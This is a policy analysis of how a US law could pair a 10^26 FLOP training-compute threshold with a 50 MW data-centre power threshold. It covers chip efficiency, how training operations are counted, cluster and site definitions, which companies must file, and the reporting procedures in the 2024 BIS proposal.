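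Utilisation has a larger effect. The run takes 125 days at 30% utilisation and 75 days at 50%. The speed of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained mostly in 8-bit could finish in roughly half the time. These figures also assume that the whole site works on one run. A developer using half of a 50 MW site would need about six months.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP has no minimum power requirement, because a smaller site can reach that total by running for longer. With H100s, a site of about 13 MW would take a year. A single site needs roughly 50 MW to finish in a quarter.

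### The same sum for newer chips

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, do more computing per watt. Chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. By Parshall's figures, an air-cooled server with eight B200 chips is rated at about 14.3 kW and has the speed of about 18 H100s, or 0.79 kW per H100-equivalent, while a liquid-cooled server with four GB200 chips needs only about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent.

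The table applies 40% utilisation to all three chips. The facility figures all use Parshall's assumptions (80% of the rating, plus 60% for cooling).

| Chip | Meaning of "50 MW" | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on site | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Facility power | 1.60 kW | 31,000 | 94 |
| H100 | IT power | 1.28 kW | 39,000 | 75 |
| B200, air-cooled | Facility power | 1.02 kW | 49,000 | 60 |
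| B200, air-cooled | IT power | 0.79 kW | 63,000 | 46 |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | Facility power | 0.84 kW | 59,000 | 49 |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | IT power | 0.66 kW | 76,000 | 39 |

On the most efficient system in the table, a 50 MW site reaches the compute threshold in six or seven weeks and could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in the full 94 days. The two thresholds are still within a factor of two of each other, which is close enough for deciding who has to report, but site power would be a poor basis for estimating how much training a company had actually done.

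### Comparison with the cluster threshold of Executive Order 14110

The executive order's hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponded to a cluster that draws much more than 50 MW. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s, which need about 130 MW for the IT equipment alone, or 160 MW for the whole facility. A 50 MW site with H100s reaches less than a third of the threshold speed.

Newer chips narrow the gap between the two thresholds. With GB200s, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second needs about 67 MW of IT power and 85 MW for the facility as a whole. The thresholds would meet if facility power fell to 0.5 kW per H100-equivalent. Below that level, a 50 MW site could exceed the order's limit.

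The hardware threshold is also ambiguous. The 2024 BIS proposal, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), measures a cluster by its theoretical maximum "integer or floating-point operations" per second. It excludes sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero and that manufacturers often include in their advertised speeds. The quoted definition doesn't specify whether the operations are 16-bit or 8-bit. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so counting 8-bit operations would halve the cluster needed to reach the threshold, to about 50,000 chips and 65 to 80 MW.

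Unlike a threshold in megawatts, a threshold in operations per second still corresponds to the same computing capacity when chips become more efficient. However, it can take effect later. The BIS proposal applied when a company acquired, developed or came into possession of a large enough cluster, which can be long after the site's owner has arranged its power supply. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. A 50 MW threshold would cover smaller sites and probably more companies.

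### How large current sites are

In September 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. That much power could run about 740,000 H100s, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days. The site's actual chips are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Dividing 946 MW by that capacity gives 0.68 kW per H100-equivalent, close to the GB200 figure in the table, though this is only a rough check because the two estimates come from different dates.

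By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had taken the lead, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain, but both are around 20 times the proposed threshold. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

This growth is recent. In 2019, a large AI cluster was about 13 MW, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites well behind the leaders can also exceed the compute threshold quickly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 has the projected 1.4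 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 98,000 and could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month.

No public count of sites above 50 MW seems to exist. Epoch AI's directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. It generally includes only sites that will have about 100 MW of IT power when complete, so it omits sites between 50 and 100 MW. It also includes sites under construction that do not yet draw 50 MW. Uptime Institute has identified more than 350 announced campuses above 100 MW since early 2021, but some of these proposed campuses will never open. A reasonable guess is that several dozen AI sites now exceed 50 MW, along with an unknown number of ordinary cloud campuses.

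The count also depends on how "site" is defined. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually within 10 km. A statute that treated each building or electricity meter separately would produce a longer list of smaller sites, some below 50 MW.

Leading sites are at a gigawatt, so a threshold of 500 MW instead of 50 MW would still cover the largest sites and would greatly reduce the number of reports the regulator receives. But it would exempt a site able to perform 10^26 operations in five days with GB200s, which would defeat the purpose of pairing the power threshold with the compute threshold. McCandlish's disclosure that some frontier models needed fewer than 10^26 operations is another reason to cover medium-sized sites.

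### Power thresholds in energy and grid law

Energy regulators have set several power thresholds for data centres and other large electricity users. They did not design these thresholds to identify dangerous AI models, but the thresholds show what a government can already require of a facility of a given size.

The European Union has one of the lowest power thresholds for reporting. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use, water use and waste heat. That is enough to power about 390 H100s, and is a hundredth of the proposed 50 MW threshold. Because the reports are annual and don't cover what the computers do, the EU can require them from thousands of ordinary businesses without great expense.

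The most useful US precedent comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (18 June 2026), FERC directed the grid operator PJM to justify or change its rules for large users. FERC considered it reasonable to define a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. The site must also connect at more than 69 kilovolts and not share its grid connection with a power plant.

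FERC's reasons were about the grid, where very large users can disturb voltage and frequency, and other customers may end up paying for new lines that the large user never needs. Companies and public bodies had suggested thresholds between 20 and 100 MW in their comments, and several favoured 50. FERC let PJM propose its own definition to suit its network. The National Law Review reports that FERC had also accepted 50 MW in PJM's rules on when on-site generation can reduce a customer's transmission charges.

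There is still no national standard. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC's June orders told each operator what FERC expected but did not impose the same terms on all of them. Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) describes the different plans with which five regional operators replied in November. Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers* reports that the Department of Energy had earlier proposed a national threshold of 20 MW and that regional thresholds ranged from 10 to 75 MW.

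A proposal from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, defines a large load as one above 50 MW and a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of IT equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). MISO can then apply some requirements to data centres but not to steelworks.

Texas set its threshold at 75 MW in Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes the bill's aims as supporting business, keeping the grid reliable and preventing other customers from paying for unused infrastructure. The House version allowed the state's utility commission to choose a lower threshold if those aims required it. It would also have required applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and describe their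 backup generators.

Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* has a threshold of 25 MW, whether or not the site is used for AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that new sites would have to estimate their electricity and water use at least 180 days before they begin operating. Congress has not passed the bill, but its schedule is a useful model for an AI rule meant to provide early notice.

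| Law or proposal | Power threshold | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of IT power | Energy and water reporting | In force |
| Sanders bill | 20 MW with dense AI hardware, or any AI use at scale | Moratorium on construction | Introduced |
| Warner bill | 25 MW | Energy and water disclosure | Introduced |
| FERC order to PJM | 50 MW peak demand | Grid studies and fair costs | Suggested definition |
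| MISO proposal | 50 MW, including 25 MW of IT equipment for computing sites | Grid reliability | Proposed |
| Markey bill | 50 MW | Energy, water and pollution reporting | Introduced |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Grid reliability and fair costs | In force |

The FERC order provides a stronger basis for 50 MW than Markey's bill does. If the grid operators adopt it, companies building new sites will already know whether those sites exceed 50 MW and will have engineering documents to prove it. European grid operators also plan individually for digital users above roughly 50 to 100 MW, according to interface. However, the 50 MW threshold agrees with 10^26 FLOP only by coincidence, because the amount of demand that can disturb a regional grid is unrelated to the amount of computing that makes a model dangerous.

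An AI rule could borrow FERC's number and its method of measurement, but copying the whole definition would leave large gaps. The definition covers only new customers, so every existing data centre would be exempt. It also excludes sites that share a connection with a power plant, an arrangement that AI companies increasingly want because it can get them electricity sooner.

Under the House version of the Texas bill, utilities could share what applicants disclosed about competing requests only with the state commission and the grid operator. A federal AI agency therefore could not assume it would receive information collected for the grid, and would need its own legal power to demand it.

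### Cloud sites, cryptocurrency mines and inference

A 50 MW threshold on its own covers many sites that could not train a frontier model. Ordinary cloud campuses can draw that much while running websites, company databases and video services on general-purpose processors. Cryptocurrency mines can exceed it with chips that perform only one kind of calculation and cannot train a neural network. If the rule isn't limited to data centres, it also covers factories. When Texas adopted technical standards for large electricity users, an industry representative objected that the grid operator lacked the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or semiconductor plants, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. An agency set up to oversee AI would have even less reason to deal with such facilities.

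The obvious way to limit a power threshold to AI clusters is to require AI chips as well, and the existing bills do this in different ways. The criterion in Sanders's bill is either racks (the cabinets that hold servers) with a supply of at least 20 kW, or cooling that brings liquid directly to the hardware. The 20 kW figure is well chosen because, according to interface, traditional data centres provide about 5 to 15 kW per rack, while AI clusters commonly use 30 to 120 kW. An inspector or engineer can also check the electrical design before any chips arrive.

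Both signs can mislead, though. A rack with two eight-chip H100 servers draws just over 20 kW, so an operator could stay below the limit by installing one server per rack in a larger building. Some cryptocurrency mines submerge their machines in liquid, so they would meet the cooling test without having any AI chips.

For its tax provisions, Warner's bill defines an AI data centre as one that has at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20% of its space or capacity for AI. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not specify how to calculate the 20%. The share could be measured by floor area, electricity, computing speed or hours of use, and the results would differ widely. MISO's requirement of 25 MW of IT equipment is easier to measure, but it includes every kind of computer, so it does not separate AI from cloud services or mining.

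A drafter could keep MISO's structure but count only AI chips and the servers that contain them. A site would then be covered if it had 50 MW of facility power and at least 25 MW of IT power for AI hardware. That hardware alone could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 150 days with H100s or 77 days with GB200s. Cryptocurrency mines and cloud campuses with a small AI section would be exempt.

Chips are among the last things to arrive at a site, so if no duty applies until they are installed, the government loses most of the early warning that justified using a power threshold. A two-stage rule would avoid this. The operator of every planned data centre above 50 MW would file a short declaration of whether it expected to install AI chips, and only operators that answered yes would have to report in full. An operator that changed its mind would have to file again. This refiling requirement matters most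 for cryptocurrency mines, because they already have large power connections and companies such as Core Scientific and IREN have converted mining sites to AI computing.

A power threshold with a chip requirement still covers inference sites, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Many of these sites could switch to training if their internal network is fast enough, and the government has an interest in knowing where that capacity is, although operators could reasonably object to filing reports on training they do not do. Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because a model produces its practice attempts through inference. A site that never runs conventional pre-training may therefore do a substantial part of a model's training.

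It is reasonable to keep inference sites above 50 MW in the register but place few duties on their operators. The operator could report the site's size and main use once, then report again only if either changed. Testing duties should be tied to individual models rather than to the site, since an inference site may run dozens of models that other companies trained and tested.

### Training on less than 50 MW

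Efficient chips also create the opposite problem, since they let a large training run fit on a site below the power threshold. A 50 MW site with H100s takes 94 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but a site with B200s can do the same on about 32 MW, and one with GB200s on about 26 MW. A developer with a new 30 MW site could therefore complete the run in three months without triggering the threshold. It would not even have to try to avoid the rule, since a sensible company would buy the newer chips anyway.

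The compute threshold would still require the developer to report the run, but the government would lose the independent check because no operator would have reported the site. That loss is small when the developer is a well-known company with an established compliance team, and more serious when it is an unknown one that has never filed a report.

Lowering the power threshold to 25 MW would restore the match with three-month runs on GB200s, but it would also cover many more cloud sites and mines. A more precise option would be to add a second trigger, so that the rule applied to any site with either 50 MW of power or AI chips with a combined top speed above 3 × 10^19 operations per second, which is what 50 MW of H100s provides. A 30 MW site with GB200s has about 3.5 × 10^19 and would be covered, while a 30 MW mine or web-hosting centre would not. Operators know which chips they have bought,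 so the calculation is simple, but the government would learn of smaller sites only when their operators ordered or installed the hardware. The rule would also have to specify 16-bit arithmetic to avoid the ambiguity in the BIS proposal.

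## Deciding which training runs, sites and companies are covered

The same model can be above or below 10^26 FLOP, depending on which computations the law requires the developer to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate practice material for the new model with a larger one. Training that larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations. The law's drafters have to decide which of these amounts count toward the new model's total. Similar choices determine whether a group of buildings reaches 50 MW and which company has to file.

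### Counting the operations in a training run

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's law will use the same wording from 1 January 2027. Later changes could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

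Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found no statistically significant performance gain below about that level. This cutoff would treat nearly identical models differently. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training could add 14% more, reach 1.03 × 10^26 and stay outside the rule, while one that added 16% would be covered. California's approach of counting all fine-tuning compute is simpler.

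BIS's proposal in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), defines training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it applies the 10^26 threshold to a "training run" rather than a model. A developer could therefore argue that pre-training and reinforcement learning are two runs, each below the threshold. Applying the threshold to the total compute used to train a model would avoid that argument.

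The rule should address reinforcement learning separately, because generating a model's practice attempts can take more computation than training on them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer that trains on one attempt in ten therefore spends 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training, so a count that left out generation would miss about three-quarters of the computation.

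*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers a usable test for which computation to count. It counts any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model's current state, including the model's own attempts at training tasks. It would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that a developer makes once and could use to train any model. A company that buys such data doesn't count the computation behind it, and the researchers see no reason to treat a company that makes its own differently.

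The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broader rule. An annex includes the computation used to generate any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

The Commission's rule is better for a law meant to give early warning, because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by shifting computation from training to data preparation. The rule should add little work, since a model close to 10^26 FLOP is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a developer that sells it in Europe already needs an estimate on this basis. Keeping records is harder, because a team may generate far more data than it uses.

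The European Commission excludes failed experiments from a model's training compute if they improve the model only through what the staff learned. It also excludes safety tests and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. But if a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10^25 operations and starts another from the saved parameters, it has to count the operations used to produce those parameters.

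A failed run may still trigger a duty. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training a model and intends to exceed 10^26 operations, so a developer that later abandons the run is still covered. An early-warning rule should work the same way, because the government wants to know about the attempt.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a much wider count, which covers every computation that could have changed a model's output. This includes training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another model supplied some of the material, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. A distilled model's count therefore includes all of its teacher's training computation. Trial models that people reject do not count, but by the same logic, trials that an automated system rejects probably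 would.

Aguirre designed these rules for a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP, where an undercount could let a forbidden model through. They are too demanding for a reporting threshold. Under them, any student of a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would count as exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even a tiny model that sorts a bank's emails. A developer that bought its training data might also not be able to tell which model generated it.

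The Commission does not count the teacher model's training, so distillation is an obvious way to stay below the threshold. Under New York's original law, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. New York removed this test in March 2026, according to Cooley.

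Pistillo and Villalobos would instead assume that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to tenfold, so a student model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations could count as 1.5 × 10^26. They acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure the saving. New York's discarded test is easier to apply. A federal drafter could revive it but replace the $5 million threshold with a minimum number of operations, since chip prices change.

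Applied to the model at the start of this section, the rules give these totals:

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 |
| European Commission | The above and private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 |
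| Aguirre | The above and the larger model's training | 4.1 × 10^26 |

The SB 53 figure assumes that "computing power" used for training does not include generating data, which the statute doesn't mention.

Numerical precision causes less disagreement. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever number format the chip uses. Erben and colleagues do the same, because changing the format only marginally affects the ability of models trained with the same number of operations. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, a developer could halve its total by switching to 8-bit and still get much the same model.

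BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, though chips often do both in a single step. A developer that counted each such step as one operation would report 8 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.6 × 10^26.

Finally, the rule has to allow for error because developers first estimate a run's compute before training ends. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. With that margin, a run estimated at 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP could actually use 10^26. Requiring notice from an estimate of 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP would prevent developers from using the margin to avoid giving notice.

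### What the 50 MW refers to

The power threshold must specify what is measured and where. The usual measure relating facility power to IT power is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the first to the second, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* compares to checking how much of a car's fuel reaches the engine. A data centre with 44 MW of IT equipment draws about 48 MW in total at a PUE of 1.1 and 62 MW at 1.4. A facility threshold of 50 MW would therefore cover only the less efficient of two such sites, although both could train the same model.

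A threshold in IT power would treat the two sites alike. But it would be harder to check before the site opens, because a utility knows how much power the whole site can draw but usually doesn't know how the operator divides it. Facility power is therefore the better trigger, provided the operator must also disclose its IT power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) makes a similar proposal for energy statistics, with separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery.

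The 50 MW threshold could apply to installed, contracted or metered power. Suppose a site has a contract for 80 MW, but in its first year its installed equipment could draw up to 45 MW and its metered power never exceeds 35 MW. The threshold would cover the site that year only if it applied to contracted power. To include sites with their own generation, the rule should use the larger of the contracted supply and the most the planned equipment could draw at once. Backup generators and duplicate cables shouldn't add to the figure, because they replace the main supply when it fails.

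Some existing texts are less precise. King & Spalding describe the threshold in Senator Warner's data centre bill as "power demand" of 25 MW, which could refer to any of these measures. In July 2025 the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* used a threshold of more than 100 MW of "new load" for AI work. Counting only new load makes sense for deciding which construction projects get faster permits, but in an AI reporting rule it would let an operator build a 40 MW site and later add another 40 MW without crossing a 50 MW threshold.

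Another problem with measured power is that demand fluctuates during training. When one phase of training ends, a large data centre's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments and then climb back, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. A smaller site could peak at 60 MW and still average less than 50 MW over a month. Any rule that uses measured power therefore has to specify the averaging period, and an hourly peak would be much harder to manipulate than a monthly average.

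### When separate machines form one cluster

The BIS proposal defines a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected by data center networking" above 300 Gbit/s, up from 100 Gbit/s in Executive Order 14110. "Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct cable between them. Without that word, an operator could describe a hall of 30,000 chips as thousands of separate clusters.

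The speed requirement distinguishes machines that can share a conventional training run from machines that are only in the same building. A full set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is one terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a single link at 100 Gbit/s and 27 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. Real clusters split the data across thousands of links, but slow links still leave expensive chips idle.

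Raising the requirement from 100 to 300 Gbit/s excludes the many ordinary cloud servers that now have 100 Gbit/s connections. Nvidia's standard H100 servers have 400 Gbit/s links and meet either requirement. Its standard A100 servers have eight 200 Gbit/s links, and the BIS text doesn't specify whether to measure one link or all eight together. A very large A100 cluster would therefore fall within the definition only if the links are measured together.

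An operator could also split a cluster on paper by putting a slower link between its halves. Each half might then stay below 10^20 operations per second while both worked on the same training run, using methods that share updates only occasionally. Exchanging one terabyte an hour over a single 100 Gbit/s link would take about 2% of each hour. So although fast links are good evidence that machines form a cluster, slow links don't show that they are separate.

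Location raises the same difficulty. The executive order counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped that condition. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, also dropped it but kept the order's figures for network and computing speed. Warner's bill refers to a "structure or group of structures" but, according to King & Spalding, does not explain how to draw the boundary.

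For the 50 MW threshold, a drafter could combine buildings under one operator's control if any of the following applies:

- They stand within 10 km of each other, the distance that Epoch AI usually uses.
- Links above 100 Gbit/s connect them.
- The operator uses them, or lets a customer use them, for the same training run.

The last condition matters most because it still works if training methods change. But it depends on the operator knowing what its customers are doing, so the distance and network conditions are still useful as simple checks.

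### Owner, operator, tenant and developer

BIS placed one duty on anyone "conducting" a large training run and another on anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. The first clearly applies to the developer, but the second could apply to the firm that builds the cluster, the operator that buys the chips, and a tenant that rents all of them for two years. All three might report the same machines, or each might assume that another had filed.

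A clearer rule would make one company responsible for each report. The operator, defined as the company that controls access to the computing equipment, would report the site. The site owner would report it instead if no operator had signed a lease yet or if several operators shared the site. The developer would report the training run, adding up the computation from every cluster it used.

Each company would still need information from the others. King & Spalding suggests that companies use their leases and project agreements to specify who will report what. Warner's bill would also cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent required disclosures, and an AI rule would need a similar provision for cloud contracts. Even if companies divide the reporting by contract, the statute should specify who is liable when a required report isn't filed.

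Companies that modify another developer's model need separate treatment. Heim and Koessler were reluctant to count fine-tuning, partly because outside companies do so much of it. If the original training counts towards the new total, a small firm that adjusts an openly available model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations immediately has a model above the threshold. SB 53 largely avoids this because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". SB 1047 was more explicit. It treated a fine-tuned model as newly covered only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A reporting rule could copy the operations figure, which would spare small firms a legal dispute over how much computing power they had "used".

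A corporate group can spread one training project over several subsidiaries. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as companies where one controls the other or both have the same controller, but it does not expressly combine their computation. If one subsidiary pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another applied 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the 10^26 threshold, but neither subsidiary would have reached it alone.

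The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) offers a partial remedy by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover subsidiaries that share a plan and independent companies that train a model together. The simplest fix is to apply both thresholds to a company and its affiliates combined and to let the group choose one member to file.

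Adding affiliates also helps cover foreign subsidiaries. The BIS proposal covers entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate entity, not a branch, so a training run it conducted overseas could fall outside the rule even if an American parent paid for it.

The drafter also has to decide whether to cover universities. BIS's definition of a company includes academic institutions, while New York exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research, along with the Empire AI research consortium. A research exemption is hard to justify in a rule meant to give the government early sight of powerful models, because the government's interest in a model does not depend on who trained it.

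### What "or" does that "and" would not

A rule that joins the two thresholds with "or" covers more than one that joins them with "and", because meeting either threshold is enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows how much this choice can matter by comparing two versions of SB 1047. In May 2024 the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation. The second condition extended coverage to more efficient models. The final version replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, so models would have fallen out of coverage as computing became cheaper.

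For the compute and power thresholds, the possible results are as follows:

| | Site of 50 MW or more | Site below 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| **Run above 10^26** | "Or": developer and operator report. "And": developer and operator report. | "Or": developer reports. "And": nobody reports. |
| **No run above 10^26** | "Or": operator reports. "And": nobody reports. | Nobody reports under either. |

The one real advantage of requiring both thresholds is that it spares ordinary inference sites. But it removes the early warning, because an operator would have no obligations until somebody planned a large enough run at its site. The operator would also have to rely on its customer to find out whether it had obligations.

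A rule that covers only developers who exceed both thresholds would also be easy to avoid. A developer could use a 49 MW site, and with H100s its run would take only about two days longer than at 50 MW. If exceeding either threshold were enough, that developer would still have to report the run. Giving operators of inference sites lighter duties would reduce their burden without opening this loophole.

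### Four cases

The cases below use facility power and H100s, with the same assumptions as the earlier conversion from megawatts to FLOP. The operator must report the site, while the developer must report the run and have the model evaluated.

| Case | Under "or" | Under "and" |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 MW site used only for inference | The operator reports the site. | Nobody owes anything. |
| A 20 MW cluster that passes 10^26 after about 234 days | The developer reports the run and has the model evaluated. | Nobody owes anything. |
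| Two linked 30 MW sites under one owner, used for a run above 10^26 | The developer owes its duties. The operator reports if the law combines the sites. | Both owe their duties if the law combines the sites; otherwise neither does. |
| A developer that rents 40 MW of a 200 MW site for a run above 10^26 | The operator reports the whole site, and the developer owes its duties. | Both owe their duties if the whole site counts; neither does if only the rented part counts. |

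Under "or", whether the inference site is covered depends on whether the 50 MW threshold counts facility power or IT power. If cooling and losses add 60% to IT power, the site has only 37.5 MW of IT power, and a threshold based on IT power would exempt it. If the site generates practice attempts for the reinforcement learning of a model above 10^26 operations, that work could count as training rather than inference, and both companies could owe duties even under "and".

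Whether the 20 MW cluster is covered depends on which operations the rule counts. Suppose the developer stops soon after day 234, having spent a quarter of its operations on reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pre-training would put the model at about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would owe nothing even if meeting either threshold were enough to trigger the obligations. A threshold for each run would have the same effect if the developer treated the two stages as separate runs. No reasonable definition of a site would bring the cluster under the rule, because 20 MW is well below the 50 MW threshold however it is measured.

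How the law treats the two 30 MW sites depends on when it combines buildings. Together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 78 days, compared with 156 for either one alone. Under the executive order's single-data-centre condition, they would count separately, while under the three conditions suggested above they would count as one cluster. The owner's identity should matter less than the operator's. If the owner leased one site to an AI developer and the other to an unrelated web-hosting company, the government would learn nothing useful from treating them as one cluster.

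In the last case, the developer's 40 MW could complete the run in about 117 days. Measuring power by tenant instead of by site would exempt the developer under "and", which requires both thresholds to be met. It could also weaken "or", which requires only one, because the owner could lease the 200 MW site to five operators with 40 MW each, and none of them would reach 50 MW. The rule could close that gap by measuring the whole site and making its owner file when several operators share it. If the developer rented 60 MW instead, BIS's phrase "coming into possession" might require it to report the cluster as well as the owner, so the rule should state that the owner's site report covers the tenant's machines.

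## What would have to be reported

A reporting rule has to specify who must file, what goes into the report and when it is due. The most detailed US federal model is the rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024, under which it would have collected information from developers and cluster owners every quarter. BIS had not put the rule into force when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, but its text and the public comments on it cover most of the choices a drafter faces.

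### The 2024 BIS proposal

Under the Federal Register text, a company would have emailed BIS a notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have listed all training runs above 10^26 operations and all acquisitions of large clusters that were under way or planned for the next six months, so a plan made well in advance would have appeared in two notices before work began.

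BIS would then send detailed questions, but it set itself no deadline for doing so. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

The questions had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, including how the company protects it against sophisticated attackers
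- who owns and holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protect them
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

The third topic covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, because the proposal did not require any.

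None of the four topics concerned clusters, although the executive order had required the Commerce Department to collect each cluster's location and total computing power. An operator that trained no models of its own could have received a questionnaire about weights and red-team tests. In its comment on the rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) proposed a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. A rule with a 50 MW threshold would need such a topic because many of the companies filing would be operators.

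BIS had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Under the proposed rule, those companies would have reported only what had changed since. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 hours a quarter.

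### Quarterly or yearly reports

Industry groups objected mainly to how often they would have to report. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports every six or twelve months and for 60 days to answer questions. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked for the same reporting frequency, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted reports once a year. All three thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low. The Chamber pointed out that a single report would need input from lawyers and from the teams that run the computers, build and test the models, and forecast customer demand.

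The estimate may well be too low, but none of the three offered an alternative. If the real burden were ten times as high, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, the work of roughly two full-time employees. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that comes to $670,000, or half a percent of the $140 million it costs to rent the chips for one run of 10^26 operations. For companies of this size, the cost is a weak reason to report less often.

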